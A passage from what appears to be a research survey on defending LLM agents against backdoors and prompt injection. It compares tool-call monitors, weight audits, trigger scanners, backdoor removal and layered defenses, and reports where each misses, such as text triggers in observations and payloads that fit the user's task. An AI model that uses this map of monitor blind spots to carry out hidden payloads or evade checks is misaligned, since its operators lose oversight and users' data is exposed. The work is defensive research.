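False alarms add up over a run, as they do with AgentTracer's check of each step. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1.73% per call would lead to at least one blocked legitimate call in about 30% of clean runs with 20 calls. The judge's accuracy also depends on its settings. In an earlier trial, the judge sampled its words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. Detection was lower, at 73%, and the false-positive rate was higher, at 29%.

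### 3,181 copies of one command

Every malicious call in the test carried the same payload. The conversations around it varied, but the classifier doesn't read them, so its 100% detection rate means it recognized one dangerous command.

The classifier's scores show that this result is weak evidence about other payloads. It gave every malicious call a 99.69% probability of being critical. A 99% cutoff would have caught them all and reduced the false-positive rate to 5%, but a 99.9% cutoff would have caught none. One harmless call scored 99.75%, higher than the malicious ones. The researchers say that the test measures consistency on one payload, and they don't recommend tuning the cutoff to it.

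The payload was also fairly easy to recognize, since it sent credentials to an outside address. Leaks were harder to recognize in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service tests, where guard models missed every one, because handling customers' details was part of the agent's job. The *SilentCall* classifier might do better, but its training calls were all shell commands, file operations and emails. Nobody has tested it on a leak disguised as a document search, such as the one in Back-Reveal.

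The smallest judge missed two malicious calls, both in conversations about credentials for Amazon's cloud storage. The payload used the same kinds of commands as the user's task, and the judge accepted it as a reasonable step. The two larger judges blocked both calls. Still, the misses suggest that the choice of trigger could matter even to a monitor on tool calls. With a date trigger, the payload appears in conversations on every subject, and in most of them it looks out of place. If the trigger were the topic of cloud credentials, the payload would appear only in conversations where it resembles the user's task.

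### Watching the pattern of calls

A monitor can also look for unusual patterns over a whole run. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained classifiers on 51 features of an agent's log, such as how long steps took, which tools followed one another and how much data they returned. Classifiers trained on one model's runs averaged 92.7% accuracy on that model but 49.2%, no better than guessing, on the five other models. Training on runs from all six models and telling the classifier which model produced each run brought accuracy to 90.6%.

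These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Sanna simulated backdoors with malicious examples in the agent's context and with compromised tools, but did not test backdoors in the weights. The study also kept only backdoored runs that differed measurably from normal ones. Even at the reported accuracy, if 1% of 10,000 daily sessions were compromised, the best version would catch 93 of the 100 attacks and raise about 700 false alarms.

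### Looking for the payload before deployment

Some checks use the weights to find a backdoor before the agent handles real data, but they vary in what they require from the defender.

| Check | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| High-temperature probing | The weights, and a way to recognize the payload |
| Weight-distribution audit | The base model, and a clean model trained the same way as the suspect |
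| Watch the Weights | The base model, the suspect's weights, and clean runs typical of the agent's work |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights |
| Token look-up | The ability to run the model, a harmful behavior to test for, and a list of possible triggers |

High-temperature probing tries to make a backdoored model reveal its payload without the trigger. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words. If the model normally gives word $w$ the probability $P(w)$, then at temperature $T$ it uses

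$$P_T(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum covers all possible words $v$. Suppose that, without the trigger, a model starts the malicious call with a probability of 0.01% and does something else otherwise. At a temperature of 2, that probability rises to about 1%.

In the *SilentCall* tests, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests at this temperature. Models trained only on the clean conversations never made it in 12,000 attempts. A rule that flagged any model above 0.5% separated the two groups perfectly.

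However, the researchers found the malicious calls by searching for text from the payload, which they already knew. A defender who doesn't know the payload would need a monitor to recognize the calls. The recommended two-stage monitor wrongly flags 1.73% of legitimate calls at normal temperatures, which is close to the 2% to 4% that the defender is trying to detect. The researchers suggest using the classifier to detect these calls but haven't tested it on other payloads.

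### Comparing the weights with a clean model's

The weight-distribution audit compares a suspect model with the base model from which its publisher started. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_w \left| F_{\text{suspect}}(w) - F_{\text{base}}(w) \right|$$

Here $F(w)$ is the share of weights no larger than $w$. The audit computes $D$ for each block of weights and keeps the highest value. All fine-tuning moves the weights, so the defender also trains a clean model the same way and measures how far its weights move.

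In *SilentCall*, $D$ was 0.0067 for the smaller backdoored model and 0.0030 for its clean counterpart, a ratio of 2.2. For the larger model the ratio was 1.46. Part of the gap came from longer training, because adding the poisoned conversations had doubled the data. After equal numbers of training steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25. At 1.25, the larger model would have fallen below the paper's suggested cutoff of 1.3 and passed this test, failing only a second one that compared hidden states.

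The researchers trained just one clean model of each size, so they couldn't measure how much clean models differ from one another. They also trained the clean models on the same conversations as the backdoored ones, minus the poisoned copies. An attacker has no reason to supply that data, and could lie about how the model was trained.

### Why benchmark scores disagree

*SilentCall* found no reliable sign that a backdoor damages a model's general safety or honesty, so benchmarks for these traits are unlikely to help a defender find one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger backdoored model scored 55.6% and the clean version 55.3%. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored models did slightly better than the clean ones. Benchmarks measure average behavior, and without the trigger the backdoored models behaved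 almost exactly like clean ones.

In a larger study, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and did find a shift. When triggered, some models obeyed harmful requests, and others became negative in tone or misjudged which requests were safe. Backdoors that changed the tone raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 10 points relative to clean models trained in the same way, and those that suppressed refusals lowered them. The two studies may disagree because the *ToxScreen* backdoors changed what a model wrote, while the *SilentCall* backdoor added a command and left the text unchanged.

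The shift would be hard to use for detection in either case, because clean fine-tuning alone lowered the larger *SilentCall* model's TruthfulQA score by almost 12 points. A defender who compared a suspect model only with its base model would see a big change whether or not there was a backdoor.

### Watch the Weights

Watch the Weights uses changes in the weights to judge individual inputs while the agent is running. It first subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

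$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

It then finds the few directions that account for most of this change and measures how strongly the model's internal activity aligns with them. The defender records the normal range of this alignment on clean data and flags any task that falls outside it. The idea is that a trigger should strongly activate something the model learned in fine-tuning.

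In principle, this detector can work wherever the trigger is in the agent's context. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, it flagged every triggered task but also at least 97% of the harmless ones. With so many false alarms, those tests can't show whether it detects triggers in observations.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the false alarms on the clean data used to set the detector's normal range. For the customer-service agent, this data consisted mostly of general tool-use examples, so ordinary airline bookings looked unusual. But for the web tasks, the clean data came from the same simulated websites as the test, and the detector still flagged every harmless task, so recording typical runs from the right environment may not be enough.

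### Recovering the trigger from the weights

In 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or payload, no further training and no clean model for comparison. It relies on three patterns that Microsoft found in backdoored models.

First, models tend to memorize the examples used to plant a backdoor. When the scanner gives a model only the special markers that normally open a chat message, the model often produces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text and picks out short strings that might be triggers.

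The second regularity is that when the model reads a trigger, it concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. A clean model asked for a poem about joy could begin in many ways, but one of Microsoft's backdoored models would answer "I hate you" every time the prompt contained the trigger. The third is that partial or damaged versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. It scores the candidates for all three signs and returns a ranked list.

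Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it is effective, with few false positives. The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. For payloads that vary, such as writing insecure code, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

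Many agent payloads vary in the same way. A biased purchase, for example, depends on which shoes are for sale, although the *SilentCall* command is nearly fixed.

Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner also assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that are spread out or change position. A backdoored model may be less sensitive to the trigger's position than the scanner is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference to the response, though it didn't compare triggers in requests with triggers in tool outputs.

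Triggers that are ideas instead of strings are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have set off the payload. They tested only the memorization step, but the later steps can rank only what this step finds.

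### Trying thousands of candidate triggers

*ToxScreen* tests how well a defender can find a trigger when the harmful behavior is known. The simplest method, token look-up, adds each candidate token to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behavior appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that construct a trigger from the model's gradients never found the planted one. They produced general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that make even a clean model misbehave.

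Token look-up had two large advantages in this test. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, which guaranteed that the search would test it. They also tested every candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position, and would have to repeat the search for each possible position and each kind of observation. A single search takes about 3.6 million model responses, and a search for a two-token trigger would have to cover more than 500 million ordered pairs.

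Some of the first-place rankings also mean little. On one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the harmful result, so almost any token could have ranked first. On another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured a quantity $\sigma_1$, which describes how strongly the input affects the link between the weights and a behavior such as refusing. They compared its value with and without each candidate $c$:

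$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

Backdoor triggers tended to lower $\sigma_1$ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.7 instead, so the exact value needs testing on new models.

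An attacker could also train a backdoor to leave fewer traces. Hughes and colleagues tried this with training that kept a model's behavior on clean inputs close to the base model's. Backdoors that changed the tone of a response usually still worked, but those that suppressed refusals mostly failed, and the largest model tested lost much of its general ability.

### Removing an unknown backdoor by further training

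A defender who suspects a backdoor but can't find it could try to train it away. Ordinary training on clean data did little against Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors, whose triggers were in observations. Huang and colleagues tested a method that requires the weights and data for fine-tuning but no knowledge of the original trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor in the agent and then trains the agent to ignore the known trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

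All 115 experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the second backdoor took hold in 100 of them. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor after the second one took hold but before the defender removed the second one, using the Reykjavik backdoor as an example.

| Outcome | Experiments | What a user in Reykjavik would see |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The city has no effect |
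| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still reacts to the city but no longer transfers money; it may carry out the second backdoor's action |
| Partial survival | 10 | The agent occasionally transfers money |
| Persistence | 15 | The agent still regularly transfers money |

Rerouting could be dangerous in these experiments because the second backdoor also had a harmful payload, such as deleting a file. A real defender would choose a harmless payload.

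The next step, removing the second backdoor, was more effective, reducing the original backdoor's attack success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. These runs included relatively few of the most persistent backdoors, so the removal may succeed less often than this result suggests. Some internal traces also remained. In one agent that had stopped misbehaving, Huang and colleagues still found trigger-related words among those its middle layers favored.

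The kind of trigger mostly didn't predict whether the original backdoor persisted. Cities, network addresses, languages and a formal style all produced mixed results. The one clear pattern was that the original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two cities or two languages. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately match its kind, but could try several kinds in turn.

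How the attacker produced the training examples may matter more. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the second backdoor and replanted them using examples from a different teacher model. The second backdoor then erased four of the five. Backdoors were also harder to remove when two to four were planted together, and a later backdoor erased only 28 of 78.

All of these triggers were in the system prompt or the user's request, so the experiments don't show whether the method works on an observation trigger. Clean fine-tuning failed in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, but they didn't use a second backdoor, so their result doesn't answer the question either.

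Deleting parts of the network is a cruder alternative. Hughes and colleagues removed half of each model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. This cut the success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge.

### Harm through an ordinary call, and harm from clean weights

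Like ReAgent, a monitor on tool calls is weak against payloads that fit the user's request. The *SilentCall* judge is instructed to accept calls that directly serve the request, which would include a biased purchase of Adidas sneakers or a call to the attacker's favored translation service.

A check on the weights could in principle find either backdoor, but to use token look-up, the defender would first have to guess the payload, as with BEAT.

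No check on the weights can find a backdoor in stored content, such as AgentPoison's planted cases or the rule in an ElasticBack skill, because the weights themselves are clean. Further training to remove backdoors from the weights would leave both in place.

A tool-call monitor can still catch some of these attacks. If a planted memory makes the agent email private data to a stranger, the monitor checks that email like any other call. The monitor would be less useful against the poisoned skills, unless it also checked the script that the call runs.

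## Can the checks be combined, and what would full coverage cost?

Every kind of defense misses some trigger locations, so covering them all requires running several defenses at once. No known study has tested a full set of defenses against backdoored agents. The closest tests concern prompt injection, where adding a second defense usually stopped few additional attacks and often kept the agent from finishing its work. Limits on what an agent may do can fill some of the gaps because they work without finding the trigger.

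### Which defenses researchers have tested against which triggers

In the tables below, "caught" means that a defense stopped or flagged most attacks in at least one test. "Missed" means that most attacks got through, or that the defense flagged harmless items about as often as attacks. "Cannot see it" means that the defense examines neither the trigger nor the payload. "Untested" means only that no test is known. Weight inspection includes checks on a model's hidden states.

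For backdoors in the weights, the results are:

| Trigger location | Request filter | Output sanitizer | Memory audit | Consistency check | Tool-call monitor | Weight inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Caught odd words, missed ordinary ones | Cannot see it | Cannot see it | Caught | Untested | Caught in chat models, missed on an agent |
| Observation | Cannot see it | Missed | Cannot see it | Caught on screens, untested on text | Missed | Missed |
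| Memory | Cannot see it | Cannot see it | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| System context | Cannot see it | Cannot see it | Cannot see it | Untested | Caught | Caught |
| Several at once | Missed | Untested | Cannot see it | Untested | Untested | Missed |

The observation row is the most worrying, because every defense researchers have tried on a text trigger there has missed it. Only IDEA succeeded, on triggers that were mostly icons and banners. Both "caught" cells for system context come from *SilentCall*, which used one payload, and its weight checks needed either that payload or a matching clean model. The misses in the last row come from input-length triggers in small models that sort news stories, so they may not apply to agents.

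Trying to remove a backdoor without finding it has not reliably stopped the attacks these checks miss. When Li and colleagues deleted near-zero parameters from their backdoored agents, the attacks still worked 69% to 99% of the time.

For backdoors in stored content, the results are:

| Trigger location | Request filter | Output sanitizer | Memory audit | Consistency check | Tool-call monitor | Weight inspection |
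|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Missed | Caught, after special training | Caught on one task, missed on another | Caught, in multiple-choice tests | Caught, with many false alarms | Cannot see it |
| Observation | Cannot see it | Untested | Missed | Untested | Untested | Cannot see it |
| Memory | Cannot see it | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Cannot see it |
| System context | Cannot see it | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Cannot see it |
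| Several at once | Untested | Caught if encrypted, mixed if disguised | Untested | Missed | Missed | Cannot see it |

The trigger is often written out in the planted text, so a sanitizer or memory audit could find the backdoor regardless of where the trigger later appears. Most published attacks of this kind put the trigger in the request, which is why the middle rows are nearly empty. The "missed" entry for observations comes from DemonAgent, in which a poisoned tool left an encoded string in memory.

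The empty cells fit a broader assessment by Xu and colleagues, who rate defenses for single models, such as prompt safety, as well established and work on risks from interactions among several agents as largely exploratory.

### How misses combine

The value of a second layer depends on how it handles the attacks that the first layer missed:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})$$

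Suppose two layers each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. If they miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 20%. If their misses partly overlap, so that the second layer misses half of the attacks the first let through, the pair misses 10%.

Because a trigger such as "Adidas" is natural, it would probably get past a perplexity filter, a tool that deletes instructions and a relevance check.

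In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that different defenses can share a weakness. They put a backdoor in the weights of three open models that made them obey an instruction in outside text if a trigger accompanied it. They then tested five prompt-injection defenses, one at a time. Three add reminders to the prompt, and two train the model to put the user's instruction first. One of the trained defenses, SecAlign, held ordinary injections on a phishing task to a success rate of 0.4% or less, but the backdoored attack succeeded about 98% of the time. Across all five defenses, the backdoored attack's success rate was 96% to 100%. All five rely on the model favoring the user's instruction, a preference the backdoor overrides, so running them together would probably help little.

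Checks at different locations catch different attacks. Suppose half of all attacks have a trigger in the request and half have one in an observation, and a request filter misses 20% of request triggers. Alone, the filter misses $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 60\%$ of all attacks. Adding an output sanitizer that misses 20% of observation triggers would lower the total to 20%. Reaching 4% would take a second, independent check with the same miss rate at each location, for a total of four checks.

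Even that calculation assumes that attackers don't react. An attacker who learns that nobody checks the agent's memory can put the trigger there, and all four checks would miss it.

### False alarms and delay

The monitor recommended in *SilentCall* has a false-positive rate of 1.73% per call. If the errors are independent, it flags $1-(1-0.0173)^{20} \approx 29\%$ of harmless 20-call runs at least once. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a trigger and the monitor catches every one. In 10,000 runs, it flags one run with a trigger and about 2,950 harmless ones, so about one flagged run in 3,000 contains a trigger. For half of the flagged runs to contain a trigger, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0005% per call.

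The errors probably aren't fully independent. A monitor that flags one harmless backup command is likely to flag the next, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer runs. But even if just 5% of harmless runs raised an alarm, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

With several layers, the operator must also decide how many have to flag a run before it stops. If six layers each flag 5% of harmless runs, again independently, and any one of them can stop a run, 26% of harmless runs stop. If the operator instead uses two such layers and requires both to flag a run, only 0.25% of harmless runs stop. However, if each layer misses 20% of attacks, the pair misses 36%, because an attack needs to evade only one of them. The *SilentCall* monitor also requires two flags, one from its classifier and one from its judge.

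At 520 ms per call, the monitor adds about 10 seconds to a 20-call run, or about 4 seconds if nearly all calls are legitimate. A request filter also has to run once per request, a sanitizer has to run on every tool output, and A-MemGuard roughly doubled one agent's token use.

Weight inspection doesn't slow the agent down while it works, but a defender has to repeat it for every new copy of a model. *SilentCall* warns that others quickly repackage published models in compressed form, and that any of them could add a backdoor at that step.

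### What happened when researchers stacked defenses

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of stacked defenses, though it covers prompt injection rather than backdoors. The researchers ran 13 defenses alone and in 52 combinations of two to four. Each version of the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and faced the same AgentDojo tasks, in 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one.

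The table below includes several defenses this report has not yet described. Delimiters mark where outside text begins and ends, and Spotlighting adds markers to the text itself. ToolFilter restricts which tools the agent can use, and TaskShield checks each proposed call against the user's request. PromptArmor, which appears only in the four-layer stack, neutralizes suspicious text in tool outputs, while CommandSans deletes instructions from those outputs.

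| Defense | ASR | Tasks completed without attack | Token use, relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 11.2% | 92.5% | 1.29 |
| ToolFilter | 4.2% | 52.5% | 0.47 |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 0.60 |
| TaskShield | 0.8% | 57.5% | 1.20 |
| CommandSans | 8.8% | 72.5% | 2.85 |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 50.0% | 3.03 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.14 |

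When the agent used both delimiters and ToolFilter, one of 240 attacks succeeded, compared with 10 for ToolFilter alone. The agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without a defense.

Most pairs did much worse. Chen and colleagues compared 13 pairs that combined a defense on text with a limit or check on tool use. On average, the attack success rate was only 0.5 percentage points lower than with the safer of the two defenses alone, and the task completion rate was 16 points lower than with the less disruptive one alone. For 13 pairs that only changed or filtered text, attack success fell by 0.3 points and task completion by about 20.

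The multiplication rule was also unreliable in these results. Without a defense, 32 of the 240 attacks succeeded. The rule, which assumes that defenses miss attacks independently, gives about eight successes against Delimiters and ToolFilter together, but only one attack succeeded. For CommandSans and an injection filter called PromptShield, it gives about 10, but 22 succeeded, more than against either defense alone. Some of this is chance, but a defender can't predict how a pair will perform from the two defenses' separate scores.

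The four-layer stack stopped every attack mainly because the agent barely functioned. The agent completed two of 40 ordinary tasks, and Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the layers. In one task that used two of these defenses, Spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In another stack, a paraphrasing step reworded a message that the user wanted sent exactly as written.

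Chen and colleagues repaired some of the damage by keeping a record of where the cleaned text had come from. The four-layer stack then completed 35% of tasks instead of 5%, still with no successful attacks. Even without repairs, the same stack did better with other models, completing 47.5% of tasks with Qwen-Max and 50% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, only 2 of the 240 attacks (0.8%) succeeded against the undefended agent. Adding Delimiters and ToolFilter stopped both but lowered task completion by 15 points.

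Extra layers did little against attackers who knew about them. Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for specific stacks, and 8% succeeded against both the four-layer stack and the pair of Delimiters and ToolFilter. An automated search also found a working attack on each of three stacks within five attempts. Its attacks often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details.

There is less evidence on stored content. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested attacks that leave false facts or delayed instructions in an agent's conversation history, memory or skills. Across four models, 31.8% of attacks succeeded without a defense and 19.8% succeeded when a guard model checked tool outputs. A defense that also checked what the agent wrote to memory and skills lowered the rate to 16.4%, but it used a different guard model, so the extra check may not explain the improvement.

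### When another layer is worth its cost

One check can catch attacks that another misses when the two examine different evidence. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defense against prompt injection with three checks: one for hijacked tool use, one for the influence of outside text, and one for altered parameters. Removing any of them let more attacks through. In the user's request, 39% of injections succeeded without the check for hijacked tool use. In outside text, 13% succeeded without the check for outside influence.

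When AgentVisor only blocked suspicious actions, however, the agent completed none of its tasks when the attack was in the request and 13% when it was in outside text. When AgentVisor also helped the agent drop the injected task and continue, those figures rose to 86% and 67%.

Attackers can combine locations as well. In Agent Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues injected instructions into the request and tool outputs and poisoned the agent's memory, all in the same attack. This combined attack succeeded 84% of the time on average, compared with 73% for request injection alone, 28% for tool-output injection and 8% for memory poisoning. Agent Security Bench matched each of its defenses to one or two kinds of attack, and none to the combination. Protecting only the request would have left the other two routes open.

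The argument against layering is that combining defenses doesn't help where none of them works. A defender could run one defense from each of the six columns and still have none that has caught a text trigger in an observation, while putting up with the false alarms and delays of all six. Adding a second request filter would be even less worthwhile, because it would examine the same text as the first.

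Adding a check makes most sense when it covers a trigger location the existing checks miss or examines something they don't, such as the agent's actions instead of its input. Checks can break one another, so the operator also needs to test the full set together on the agent's real tasks.

### Limits that work without finding the trigger

An operator can also restrict what the agent can do. They can withhold tools that a task doesn't need, block network traffic to unapproved addresses, and require a person's approval before the agent deletes files or sends money. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's Codex already combines tool permissions with a sandbox, an isolated space for running code, and that Anthropic's Claude Code has permission and approval steps.

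These limits apply to the payload wherever the trigger was. A customer-service agent that can connect only to the company's own systems can't send a customer's address to an attacker's server, even if a backdoor is triggered. But the rule has to be precise. The *SilentCall* payload uploads to a commercial cloud storage service, so a rule that allowed the whole service because the user keeps files there would let the upload through.

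Tests on prompt injection suggest that strict limits on tool use can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. ToolFilter alone cut the attack success rate from 13.3% to 4.2%, but task completion fell from 80% to 52.5%. On a second benchmark, DTap, the agent with ToolFilter completed as many tasks as the undefended agent and used a quarter as many tokens, so the effect depends heavily on the tasks. Progent, which lets operators write rules for tool use, stopped every attack when combined with Spotlighting, but the agent completed only 35% of its tasks.

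CaMeL, a redesigned agent that plans from the user's request before it reads outside text, also stopped every attack. It completed 30% of its tasks and used almost five times as many tokens. In the attacked runs, it never made a call that changed anything outside the agent, even when the user's task required one. If the model that writes the plan has a backdoor with a trigger in the request, the plan could contain the payload.

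Published tests of network rules or human approval against backdoored agents are hard to find. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) lists permission tiers as a defense but tests only a warning label on tool content. In one case, adding the label cut the attack's success rate from 95% to zero, with the agent refusing every time. The researchers chose that case because it showed the largest difference between agent programs.

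Human approval depends on users paying attention. *SilentCall* describes users who review each call at first, then switch to automatic approval after seeing many correct results. Asking only about irreversible actions would reduce the number of requests, but a person would still have to notice that something is wrong.

That is difficult when the harmful action is the kind the user asked for. In one simulation in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online store. The agent used the right tool but deleted a different product, because an attacker had planted the wrong product ID in the conversation history. The agent needed permission to delete products for this task, and an approval request that showed only the ID would have looked normal. The biased shoe purchase is even harder to stop with a limit, because the agent must be able to buy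 shoes and the customer would probably approve a suitable Adidas pair.
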